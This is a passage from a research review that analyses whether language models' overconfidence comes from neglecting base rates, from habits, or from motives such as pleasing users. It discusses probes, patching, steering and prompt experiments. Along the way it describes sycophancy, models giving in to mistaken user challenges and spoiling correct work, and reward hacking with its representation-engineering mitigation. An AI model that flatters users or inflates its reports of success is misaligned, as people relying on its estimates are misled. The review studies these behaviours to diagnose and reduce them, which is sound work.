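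Another set of probes predicted which option the hint had named. In Qwen, on one test set with expert hints, their accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. By the end, accuracy was above 86% in every setting for Qwen and Gemma, and it was high even when the model had rejected the hint. A probe's ability to recover the hinted option therefore doesn't show that the hint influenced the response.

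Here "motivated" means only that the hint changed the answer, which is broader than its meaning in motivated overconfidence. Nothing in the prompt makes agreement more rewarding, and following an expert can be a reasonable use of evidence. The probes may also have simply detected whether the hinted option is correct. A model that is usually right will mostly give aligned responses to correct hints and motivated responses to wrong ones, so a probe could do well without detecting motivation. Comparing only responses to wrong hints would test this.

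Mirtaheri and Belkin's paired prompts would work well for studying confidence, which they didn't measure. A researcher could ask a model for the chance that a patch works, once with "I hope it works" in the prompt and once with a neutral sentence of the same length, and record how much the hope raises the estimate. The researcher could then test whether a probe can predict that difference before the model writes a number.

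### Reading both estimates in a crossed design

A more direct test would vary the base rate and the user's hopes, and measure both the stated estimate and the probe's estimate each time. With a base rate of 10% and evidence with an LR of 2, the right answer is 18%. Pure cases would look like this, with a shift of 0.85 in log-odds wherever there is a motive or habit:

| Cause | Internal, no hope | Stated, no hope | Internal, user hopes for success | Stated, user hopes for success |
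|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete neglect | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Motive that changes only the report | 18% | 18% | 18% | 34% |
| Motive that changes the internal estimate too | 18% | 18% | 34% | 34% |
| Habit of writing high numbers | 18% | 34% | 18% | 34% |

Reward-driven optimism that affects every answer would look the same as a habit of neglecting context. Repeating the test with a base rate of 60% would show whether an internal estimate that seems sound follows the base rate.

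If the probe's training prompts state true base rates, the probe can learn to combine them with the evidence even if the model never does. Its output will then look like a sound "internal estimate" even when the model neglects base rates completely. Training the probe on prompts without base rates avoids this. If a test prompt then includes a base rate, the probe's estimate should change only if the model's activations have moved in the direction that the probe associates with success. The added sentence might move them for some other reason, so the researcher should also test a sentence with an irrelevant percentage.

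Sarfati and colleagues ran a similar test with news articles, removing articles from the prompt or adding misleading ones and comparing how the model's stated estimate and the probe's estimate changed. Across 1,792 cases, the two estimates moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In that model, at least, new information usually affected both estimates, so a base rate that changed only one of them would be unusual.

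## Which parts of the network raise the stated confidence?

A probe can find information about success in a model's activations, but it can't show whether the model uses that information to produce its stated confidence. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether the stated confidence changes.

Researchers have three main ways to find which parts of a network raise its stated confidence. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, which shows whether they carry enough information to produce a behaviour. Ablation replaces a part's activations with something uninformative, usually their average over many questions, which shows whether the behaviour depends on that part. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, such as the one from unconfident runs towards confident ones.

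### Where Gemma stores its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used all three methods, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They showed Gemma trivia questions with its earlier answers and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma was right 77% of the time, with an ECE of 0.12. Its AUROC was 0.71, so its ratings carried information about which answers were right.

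The prompt gave the question and answer first, then a newline, the instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating. Models like Gemma pass information between tokens through attention, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The activations at the newline therefore cannot depend on the request for a rating. If they already contain an estimate that affects the rating, Gemma must have computed that estimate without a request for one.

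To get a steering direction, Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations on 25 questions where it rated its answer almost certain to be right, then subtracted the average for 25 questions where it rated its answer as having no chance. Gemma's answers were correct in both groups, so the direction reflects confidence rather than correctness. Adding it at the newline raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but mostly in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the newline.

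The next experiment damaged the answer and then repaired one part of the run. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with average activations from 100 other questions, and Gemma's rating fell to the lowest class even where it had been high. They then restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer and measured how much of the lost confidence came back:

recovery = (rating after repair − damaged rating) / (original rating − damaged rating)

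Restoring the newline in layer 25 recovered 24.3%, while restoring the next token recovered nothing. The partial recovery from the newline suggests that Gemma also relies on other tokens, or on the newline in several layers at once. Similarly, ablating the newline only partly disrupted the ratings. Restoring the final colon in a late layer recovered almost everything, as expected, because that token's last activations directly produce the rating.

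Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the newline carries information about confidence or only the content of the answer, from which later tokens would work out a rating. They swapped newline activations between unrelated questions of similar length. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than the disruption from swaps between questions with similar confidence, so the newline carries information about confidence that applies to other questions too.

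Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens to find the route the information takes. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, as in the control | none |
| Final colon to newline | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| Newline to answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |

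Gemma seems to gather confidence from the answer, store it at the newline, and read it out later. In the original prompt, however, blocking the connection from the colon to the newline changed nothing, probably because the information also travels through the hundred or more tokens of instructions between them.

The newline played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. But ablating the newline had no effect in Magistral, apparently because the end of its written reasoning carried the same information. Models that reason at length may therefore not store this information at a single point.

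### More than token probability

Gemma's rating could still be a simple readout of how probable it found the words of its answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with variance partitioning. They predicted the rating from token probabilities alone, then from token probabilities and newline activations together, and took the difference:

share unique to the activations = R² (both) − R² (token probabilities alone)

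In a regression, six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the mean and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's confidence ratings. Adding the newline activations from layer 40 raised this share by 38 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma evaluates how well its answer fits the question.

The regression doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it explains variation in the rating rather than in correctness. A tendency to sound sure about certain topics would also count towards the 38 points. The mean token probability predicted which answers were right slightly better than the rating did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

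A model's commitment to its answer may also explain the extra variation. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model decided whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

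In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer, before the option to abstain appeared, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would abstain. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles.

A model's outputs often predict each other better than they predict the truth, since they may depend on the same mistaken estimate. To control for this, Kumaran took four models that don't reason before answering and removed from their stated confidence everything that calibrated token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance. Part of the stated confidence seems to reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

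*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that steering Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence made it abstain from answering less often, and steering it towards low confidence made it abstain more often.

A model that is too ready to stand by its answers would be overconfident even without a user to please or a base rate to neglect. This would appear as a high c in the log-odds equation. Kumaran suggests that training may reward signals of this readiness without tying them to correctness. The cause would then be reward-driven optimism, but the experiments don't show how the readiness arose.

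### Could a base rate arrive too late?

If a model forms its estimate at the newline after the answer, a base rate can influence that estimate only if it comes before the newline, because the model can't use later tokens when it processes the newline. The model would have to combine a later base rate with the estimate it had already stored. It may therefore give a base rate less weight (a lower w) when the prompt states it after the answer, but the experiments on Gemma did not test this.

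Reading-comprehension tests offer indirect support. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters a passage, a question and four answer options. Accuracy averaged 69% when the passage came first and 55% when it came last, which is about the same as with no passage. Ok and Lee argue that when the passage comes last, a model processes the options before it has seen the passage and then largely fails to use the passage.

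Blocking attention from the options to the passage cut accuracy to 42% when the passage came first. When the passage came last, copying in the options' activations from a passage-first run raised accuracy by 6 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.

Blocking attention did more damage than moving the passage to the end, even though the options can't draw on the passage in either case. The blocking probably disrupted something else too, so the fall to 42% overstates how much the models depend on this one connection.

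A researcher could test the conjecture using base rates of 10% and 60%. The first version of the experiment would state the base rate before a coding task, and the second would state it between the model's answer and the request for an estimate. A third version would repeat the answer after the late base rate, which gives the model a second newline that can draw on both the answer and the base rate. If the conjecture is right, w should be lower in the second version than in the first and recover at least partly in the third. Repeating the answer might change confidence by itself, so the experiment also needs a version with an early base rate and a repeated answer.

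The result could easily be the opposite, because a single percentage is easier to use than a passage, and one given late is close to where the model writes its estimate. The difference may also be small in reasoning models, which can reread the base rate as they work. In the reading tests, asking models to think step by step halved the gap between the two orders.

The position of a motive could matter for the same reason. If "I hope it works" comes after the answer, it can't change the estimate stored at the newline, so any effect must arise later. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether an instruction to respond "confidently" would change the stored estimate or only the way the model reports it. Placing such a sentence before or after the answer would be an easy first test.

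### A circuit for confidence in wrong answers

The experiments on Gemma traced confidence in general, while *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts that make a model confident when it is wrong. The researchers mainly used two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered factual questions and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the researchers copied the prompt and replaced only the model's answer with the true one.

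They needed a measure of confidence that responds smoothly to small changes in the network, so they used the scores the model gives to possible next tokens before it writes a number. Researchers call these raw scores logits, but they are not the log-odds of an estimate as in the earlier equation. If z(c) is the score for the first token of the number c, the measure is:

D = average of z(c) over {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average of z(c) over {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

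A high D means the model favours high numbers. Taking the difference cancels changes that shift every score equally. When the true answer replaced the model's own, the change in D correlated with the change in stated confidence at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit only in cases where inserting the true answer sharply lowered D. Other replacements lowered the model's confidence by similar amounts. In Qwen, the true answer lowered D by 8.5 on average, a plausible wrong answer by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase of similar length by 8.7. The researchers conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

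Some of this may be ordinary judgement. A model presumably gives the answer it finds most plausible, so it has reason to be less confident in an answer substituted for it, even if that answer is true. The circuit may therefore reflect the model's honest mistakes as well as any additional inflation of its confidence.

To find the circuit, Zhao and colleagues treated the network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Its edges are the connections between them. Qwen has 527,743 possible edges, so patching them one at a time would take too long. Edge attribution estimates the result instead:

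importance of an edge ≈ (difference in its signal between the two prompts) × (average sensitivity of D to that signal)

The method measures D's sensitivity to each connection at five points between the two prompts and averages the results. This makes the method less likely to miss an important connection if D happens to be insensitive to it at one point.

Keeping only the 3,000 highest-ranked edges, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced more than 70% of the difference in D between the two prompts. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of D, depending on the model and question set. In Qwen on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, D fell from 10.05 to 2.13.

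Removing components one at a time confirmed that only some of them affected the stated confidence on their own, mostly MLP blocks and attention heads in the middle and late layers. Several early blocks in Llama ranked highly, but removing any one of them changed nothing, so they probably just pass information on. Within each model, most of the top ten components were the same across question sets.

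### Better calibration, but less discrimination

Zhao and colleagues then intervened on the top ten components and tested the models on all 14,267 PopQA questions, including those they had answered correctly. Mean ablation replaced each component's output with a fixed average. Steering subtracted part of the average difference between the original prompts and those with the true answer, with α setting how much:

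| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| | Mean ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| | Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| | Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| | Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |

Mean ablation made Llama almost perfectly calibrated, but Llama would also be well calibrated if it always stated its average success rate, p. Its Brier score would then be p(1 − p), which is 0.161 when p is about 20%.

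Llama's results before the ablation suggest that its success rate was close to 20%. Its average confidence was about 57 points too high, which contributes 0.57², or 0.325, to the Brier score. This leaves 0.170 of the original 0.495, and a success rate of 20% would account for 0.16 of that. The ablated model therefore did about as well as one that stated the same confidence for every question, which makes sense because the ablation fixed the ten components' output across questions.

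The comparison with steering supports this reading. With α at 0.5, Llama's ECE was more than three times as high as after ablation, yet its Brier score was lower, so the steered estimates must have separated right answers from wrong ones better. Qwen answered about 17% of the questions correctly, and a constant estimate at that rate would have a Brier score of 0.141. Steering was only slightly better, at 0.130.

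The interventions were also less effective on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Mean ablation lowered Llama's ECE only from 0.171 to 0.166 and slightly worsened its Brier score. On PopQA, Platt scaling of Llama's stated numbers achieved an ECE of 0.008 without changing the network. A large improvement in calibration therefore doesn't by itself show that an intervention has removed the cause of the overconfidence.

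### Why finding the circuit doesn't settle the cause

Both context neglect and motivated overconfidence could work through these components. If a model ignores a low base rate, its late layers receive an estimate that is too high and turn it into a high number. If training rewarded high estimates, it may have strengthened the same layers so that they produce high numbers whatever estimate they receive. Weakening these layers would lower the stated estimate in both cases.

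Zhao and colleagues used prompts that contained neither a base rate nor a user's hopes, so their experiments can't measure w or m. The researchers suggest that post-training may have strengthened the tendency and propose comparing versions of a model from different stages of training. Miao and Ungar provide some evidence that part of the mechanism existed before post-training. They found a direction that changes stated confidence in a base model and also changes it in the instruction-tuned version. Post-training could still have changed how strongly the model uses that direction.

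Researchers could still use the circuit to trace how the two influences reach the estimate. They could run the same prompt with "I hope it works" and with a neutral sentence, then copy the circuit's outputs from the hopeful run into the neutral one. If the estimate rose by the full value of m, the user's hope would be acting through the circuit. Repeating this with base rates of 10% and 60% would show how much of the base rate's effect also passes through the circuit.

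### Can researchers isolate a motive?

A stronger experiment would remove the motive inside the network without changing the base rate. This requires a direction in the network's activations that represents pleasing the user or the grader and little else.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found promising candidates for these parts in several open models. They used simple sums and facts that the models knew, with users who made true or false claims. To find a direction for each behaviour, they subtracted the average activations without the behaviour from the average with it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with true and false claims were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to 0.07. Praise for the user had a third direction.

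Steering along any one of these directions changed the corresponding behaviour and barely affected the others. However, the models almost never agreed with false claims without steering, so the main test showed that steering could add this kind of sycophancy, but not that it could remove it.

A steering direction can also reduce honest agreement if it is built without separating true claims from false ones. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) built such a direction for Llama 3 8B by subtracting the model's average activations when it agreed from those when it disagreed. Buchan then presented the model with both sides of each topic. Steering cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but it also cut agreement with facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14%. If a researcher used this direction on a coding agent, the agent's estimates might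 fall because it had become less likely to agree, even when nobody had given it a reason to please.

Some models may not have a usable direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding none for giving in when a user pushes back. It recommends checking that a direction can distinguish the behaviour before using it to intervene.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a way to find directions related to reward, using pairs of sentences that differ only in one concept, such as awareness that an automated grader will check the output. The researchers extract a direction from 60 pairs and validate it on another 20. In a similar set of pairs, one sentence could describe a grader who gives high marks for high estimates, and the other a grader who gives high marks for accurate ones.

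Removing such a direction may also remove something useful. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu and Yuksekgonul, 2026) identified a small set of neurons that predict how much reward a model can expect from its current position. The same neurons predict the model's confidence, which makes sense because a solution that is likely to work is also likely to score well. Suppressing them might lower justified estimates as well as inflated ones.

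*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes another side effect. Steering a model away from reward hacking also pushes it towards finishing the task, which can lead it to submit a solution that fails. If the same intervention changed a confidence estimate, the cause might be this push towards finishing rather than the effect on reward hacking.

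Complicated interventions make it even harder to tell what caused a change. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, examined one that scales the activations around a target-specific average and applies a filter for a trait such as sycophancy or optimism. Removing only the filter changed the wording of 285 out of 480 responses but made no clear difference to how strongly they expressed the trait. A researcher who had compared the full intervention only with the untouched model might have credited the filter with an effect it didn't have.

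### Patching the base rate and removing the motive

The proposed experiment combines two interventions on the same prompts. A user hopes that a patch works, the prompt states a base rate of 10%, and the evidence has an LR of 2. The first intervention copies activations at the base-rate tokens from an otherwise identical prompt that states 60%. The second removes a direction d, scaled to length 1, from the activations h:

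h′ = h − (h·d)d

The first part has a precedent. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that probes could read the counts of earlier outcomes almost perfectly from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. Copying the relevant part of the activations into a run with different counts largely restored the original predictions, while copying random parts had much less effect. The model was therefore using the counts as well as encoding them.

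Patching the base-rate tokens in every layer would have the same effect as writing 60% in the prompt, so the useful comparison is between layers. If patching works in early layers but not in later ones, the base rate has already spread to the rest of the network by the later layers. Tsvilodub and colleagues could read a model's beliefs at every position and depth they tested, so the base rate may spread quickly. Patching the newline after the answer as well would show whether the base rate reaches the stored estimate.

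With the patch applied in early layers, pure cases would produce these estimates:

| Cause | No intervention | 60% patched in | Motive removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete neglect (w = 0) | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Motivated shift (m = 0.85) | 34% | 87.5% | 18% | 75% |
| Complete neglect caused by the motive | 67% | 67% | 18% | 75% |
| Fixed habit (c = 0.85) | 34% | 87.5% | 34% | 87.5% |

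The difference between the first two columns gives w while the motive is active, and the difference between the last two gives w without it. The difference between the first and third columns gives the effect of the motive at a base rate of 10%. The third row would be the most interesting result. Patching alone does nothing there, which looks like ordinary neglect, but the model starts to use the base rate once the motive is removed.

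The fixed habit could still come from reward. If removing a reward-related direction lowered c, estimates would fall even with a neutral user, which would suggest reward-driven optimism. Removing only directions for agreeing with users would probably not reveal this effect, so the experiment should test both kinds of direction.

Several controls are necessary. Removing a random direction from the activations shows how much any intervention would disrupt the estimate. Asking the model about true claims, as Buchan did, shows whether it still agrees when it should. Training a new probe after the removal tests whether the motive is gone. When Razdan and Balamurugan used a method designed to erase traits from activations, new probes still identified the traits with 66% accuracy, compared with 89% before the erasure and the 50% expected from guessing.

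Researchers must also repeat the removal with a neutral user and with both base rates. If it lowers the log-odds by the same amount every time, it may only have reduced the model's confidence overall, as steering the circuit did in Qwen and Llama. A fall that appears only when the user hopes for success would be evidence of motivated overconfidence in response to the user, provided the model remains just as good at telling working patches from broken ones.

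## Does a prompt that reduces overconfidence reveal its cause?

Changing a prompt is much easier than removing a motive from a network, so prompts are a convenient way to look for the cause of overconfidence, though they may not identify it reliably. Flattery seems to be the cause if telling a model not to flatter the user lowers its estimates, and context neglect seems to be the cause if the estimates fall when the model is told to consider how often such tasks fail.

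This inference fails if the prompt lowers every estimate alike. Suppose it subtracts 0.85 from the log-odds of each estimate. With a base rate of 10% and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the right answer is 18%. A model that ignores the base rate would go from 67% to 46%, and one that inflates its estimates to please the user would go from 34% to 18%. Both become less overconfident, even though the first still ignores the base rate. A general warning about optimism, like the one in OptimismBench, could work this way.

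A prompt can lower confidence by adding a motive. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, asked five Gemini models whether patches met each requirement of a task, before and after a user complained without naming a failing case. Across 10,323 checks, the complaint lowered confidence about as much on requirements that the patch met as on those it didn't. The complaint gave the models a motive to back down but very little information about the patch, yet it would have made an overconfident model look better calibrated.

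### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues' February 2026 coding study includes a test that can detect such a uniform shift. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines on average. Separate agents running on the same model made the estimates, some before the work began, some during it, and some after seeing the finished patch. A final group also saw the finished patch but was prompted to look for bugs before estimating.

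| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |

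In Kaddour and colleagues' study, agents that gave estimates before starting work were about as overconfident as those reviewing a patch, and Gemini was far more overconfident before starting. Defending finished work therefore can't be the main cause of overconfidence in that study, though it is a popular explanation. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found overconfident agents, suggests that an agent that has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it, but doesn't test this.

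Estimates made before the work also tended to separate successes from failures better than the ordinary review did. The AUROC was 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, though none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimating beforehand gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of a setting would be hard to find. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

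During the work, confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the attempt succeeded. Claude's average ended up below its actual success rate, and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. The prompt at this stage included an instruction to consider signs of confusion, which may explain part of the fall, and Claude's average was back at 61% for the finished patch. The lower averages are therefore not enough to show that watching the work corrects overconfidence.

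More recent studies have found similar declines. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents on long tasks were 77% confident on average halfway through and 65% confident at the end, but their success rate was 31%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight newer models on tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. The models initially forecast near-complete success and lowered their forecasts as they worked, but the forecasts were still too high at the end.

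### Separating a shift from added signal

The bug-finding prompt improved calibration over the ordinary review in all three models. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 in GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 in Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 in Claude. To find out why, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far confidence fell on patches that worked and on patches that failed. A uniform shift would lower confidence equally on both, while a prompt that helps the reviewer recognise bad patches should lower it more on the failures.

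| Model | Fall on working patches | Fall on failed patches | p-value for the difference | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT's result looks like a uniform shift. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviewer's estimates gave an expected calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

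The prompt may have added real signal in Gemini and Claude, but the sample is too small for us to be confident. Only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's worked. If the true differences are as large as the observed ones, a new study would need roughly 440 tasks for Gemini and 270 for Claude to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Both models changed in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging, but they worked on the same tasks, so the two results aren't fully independent.

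The size of the fall in estimates can also mislead, because a given shift in log-odds moves estimates near 100% by fewer percentage points than estimates near 50%. If working patches start with higher estimates, a uniform shift will lower them less than broken ones, which looks as if the model has become better at telling the two apart. AUROC avoids this problem because a uniform shift doesn't change how the estimates are ranked.

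Kaddour and colleagues also report that the three models agreed less often under the bug-finding prompt but were right more often when they did agree. Before the work began, they predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks and were right on 13% of those. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% and were right on 38% of those. A uniform downward shift in the estimates could also produce this pattern, because most attempts fail and pushing more estimates below 50% makes more of the predictions correct.

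None of the reviewers were as accurate as a constant forecast equal to each model's success rate. That forecast would give Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the bug-finding reviews scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

### Why added signal would not identify the cause

Even if a larger study confirmed that the bug-finding prompt helps Claude recognise bad patches, the cause of the original overconfidence would still be unclear, because the prompt changes both the reviewer's goal and what the reviewer looks at. Bug-finding agents took 23.4 steps on average, compared with 12.7 for ordinary reviewers.

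One patch for the website Open Library added a field to a list. The ordinary reviewer found this plausible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer read further, noticed that another function would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Both reviewers could have read that function. The ordinary reviewer may have missed it because it didn't search widely enough, or it may have stopped early because it was inclined to approve. The bug-finding prompt would help in either case.

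The prompt may also change the base rate that the model assumes, because an instruction to find problems suggests that there are some. A lower assumed base rate subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every estimate, so its effect would look just like that of removing a habit or motive.

Changing what a reviewer has to produce can alter its judgement without giving it any new evidence. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models correct and faulty versions of short programs and asked whether each met its requirements. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A longer one asked for the yes or no first, then an explanation and a fix if the answer was no. On the HumanEval programs, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct versions with the short prompt and 73% with the long one. It accepted 2.4% of the faulty versions with the short prompt and none with the long one.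 The long prompt made GPT-4o much stricter, and its share of right verdicts fell from 86% to 63%. The explanation can't have informed the verdict, because it came afterwards.

### Prompts that change one thing

To separate the effect of the goal from that of the evidence, a researcher could save the files that a bug-finding agent opened and give them, without the agent's comments, to two new reviewers who can't open anything else. The researcher would ask one to confirm that the patch works and the other to find faults. Any difference between their estimates would come from the goal. To test the effect of the evidence, the researcher would ask two other reviewers the same neutral question, giving one the files that the bug-finding agent opened and the other the files that the ordinary reviewer opened.

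A third comparison would ask an agent to search for evidence that the patch works, for as many steps as the bug-finding agent took. If the benefit comes from extra scrutiny, both searches should improve AUROC. If the effect comes mainly from what the agent is told to look for, the two searches should push estimates in opposite directions.

Even these prompts don't fully isolate a motive. A goal affects which parts of a file the model attends to, and a model told to confirm a patch may give a high estimate just to follow the instruction.

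In one experiment, Bui had Gemini models review finished reports and calculations that a user had challenged. Some first recorded their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence, either before or after reading the challenge. When the challenge was mistaken, the models spoiled correct work in 12% of cases if they made the record before reading the challenge, 45% if they made it afterwards, and 55% if they made no record. The instructions for the record were the same at both times, so the challenge must have affected how the models assessed their own evidence. This looks like a motive causing context neglect, although a challenge is also weak evidence of a fault.

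Changing only the information a model receives can reduce its overconfidence by improving its results, even if its predictions of success stay the same. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), giving agents more information improved both their calibration and their results, while more reasoning had virtually no effect on calibration. This seems to favour neglect over a motive, but a researcher has to check whether the agents' predictions fell.

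### Do reviewers prefer their own model's patches?

A model may overrate a patch because it wrote the patch itself. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, a difference of 23 points (p = 0.001). Gemini's estimates averaged 72% for its own patches and 91% for GPT's, so it favored the other model's work by 19 points. Estimates were too high in all four cases, so Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference can't explain the overconfidence.

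GPT favored its own patches by 23 points, but this is weaker evidence of self-preference than it seems, because the other reviewer also favored GPT's patches, by 19 points. Let A be the advantage that GPT's patches have with any reviewer, and O the bonus that a reviewer gives its own model's work. Then A + O = 23 and A − O = 19, so A is 21 points and O is 2. An effect of 2 points is far too small to detect with 25 tasks. GPT's patches also worked more often over the full set of tasks, 35% against 22%, which justifies part of the 21 points.

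This test doesn't rule out the ownership bias that appears when an answer is in the model's own turn instead of the user's. The reviewers received each patch as a proposal to assess, so they could recognise their own model's work only by its style.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), which asks a model how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, then asks for the answers in a separate prompt. Compared with the most similar baseline, a quiz prompt that asks for the ten answers and the number right together, AFCE reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 38.7 to 13.8 points in Claude 3 Sonnet, from 24.7 to 14.5 in Llama 3 70B, and from 17.9 to 13.2 in GPT-4o, averaged over nine sets of science questions. The paper reports a larger improvement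 for GPT-4o, but its column of averages appears to swap the results for GPT-4o and Claude.

Asking a model about its ability before it answers could reduce overconfidence whether the cause is motivation or neglect. The model has not yet produced an answer that it could be motivated to defend, or a plausible one that could distract it from the difficulty of the question. Asking first might also just produce lower confidence estimates.

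Some evidence suggests that AFCE simply lowers confidence estimates across the board. On college biology, where Llama and Claude were right about 90% of the time, it raised their ECE from 5.0 to 17.1 points and from 7.9 to 17.1, respectively. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can cause underconfidence on easy tasks. However, AFCE also made GPT-4o's estimates more sensitive to difficulty, which a uniform shift wouldn't do.

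On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 78% with the quiz prompt and 25% with AFCE, while its accuracy was 36% with both. The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for AFCE here. That can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points. Xu and colleagues say the mechanism behind AFCE remains unclear.

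The method may not work for agents. Kaddour and colleagues had agents make estimates before starting the work, which is a similar intervention, and on average these estimates were no less overconfident than the ordinary reviews.

### Asking for several estimates

Another remedy is to ask for several possible answers with a probability for each. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3 Sonnet had an average ECE of 16.3 points with this method, compared with 33.2 when it gave one answer and one confidence level. But if the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, any probability given to other answers leaves less for the first, so confidence would fall whatever had made it too high.

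Bui's prompt for difficult exam questions asks a model to list the claims its answer depends on, check the weakest, and multiply their probabilities. Three claims at 80%, 75% and 80% give a confidence of 48%. The prompt also forbids confidence above 80% if any claim is unverified. The prompt reduced overconfidence by 11 to 21 points in four Gemini models, but much of the reduction may come from the arithmetic. Accuracy also rose by 1 to 5 points, so the checking probably helped.

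Asking for several estimates can also make matters worse. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave four models problems that require Bayes' rule and measured how far their answers were from the correct probability:

| What the prompt asked for | Average error |
|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 points |
| Several estimates | 7.8 points |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 points |
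| One estimate after working through the arithmetic | 0.8 points |

Asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points on this task, and by 2.05 and 3.88 points on two measures from another task. When Jhang averaged the same weighted answers equally instead, the errors changed by less than 0.1 points, so the request for weights had changed which estimates the models wrote.

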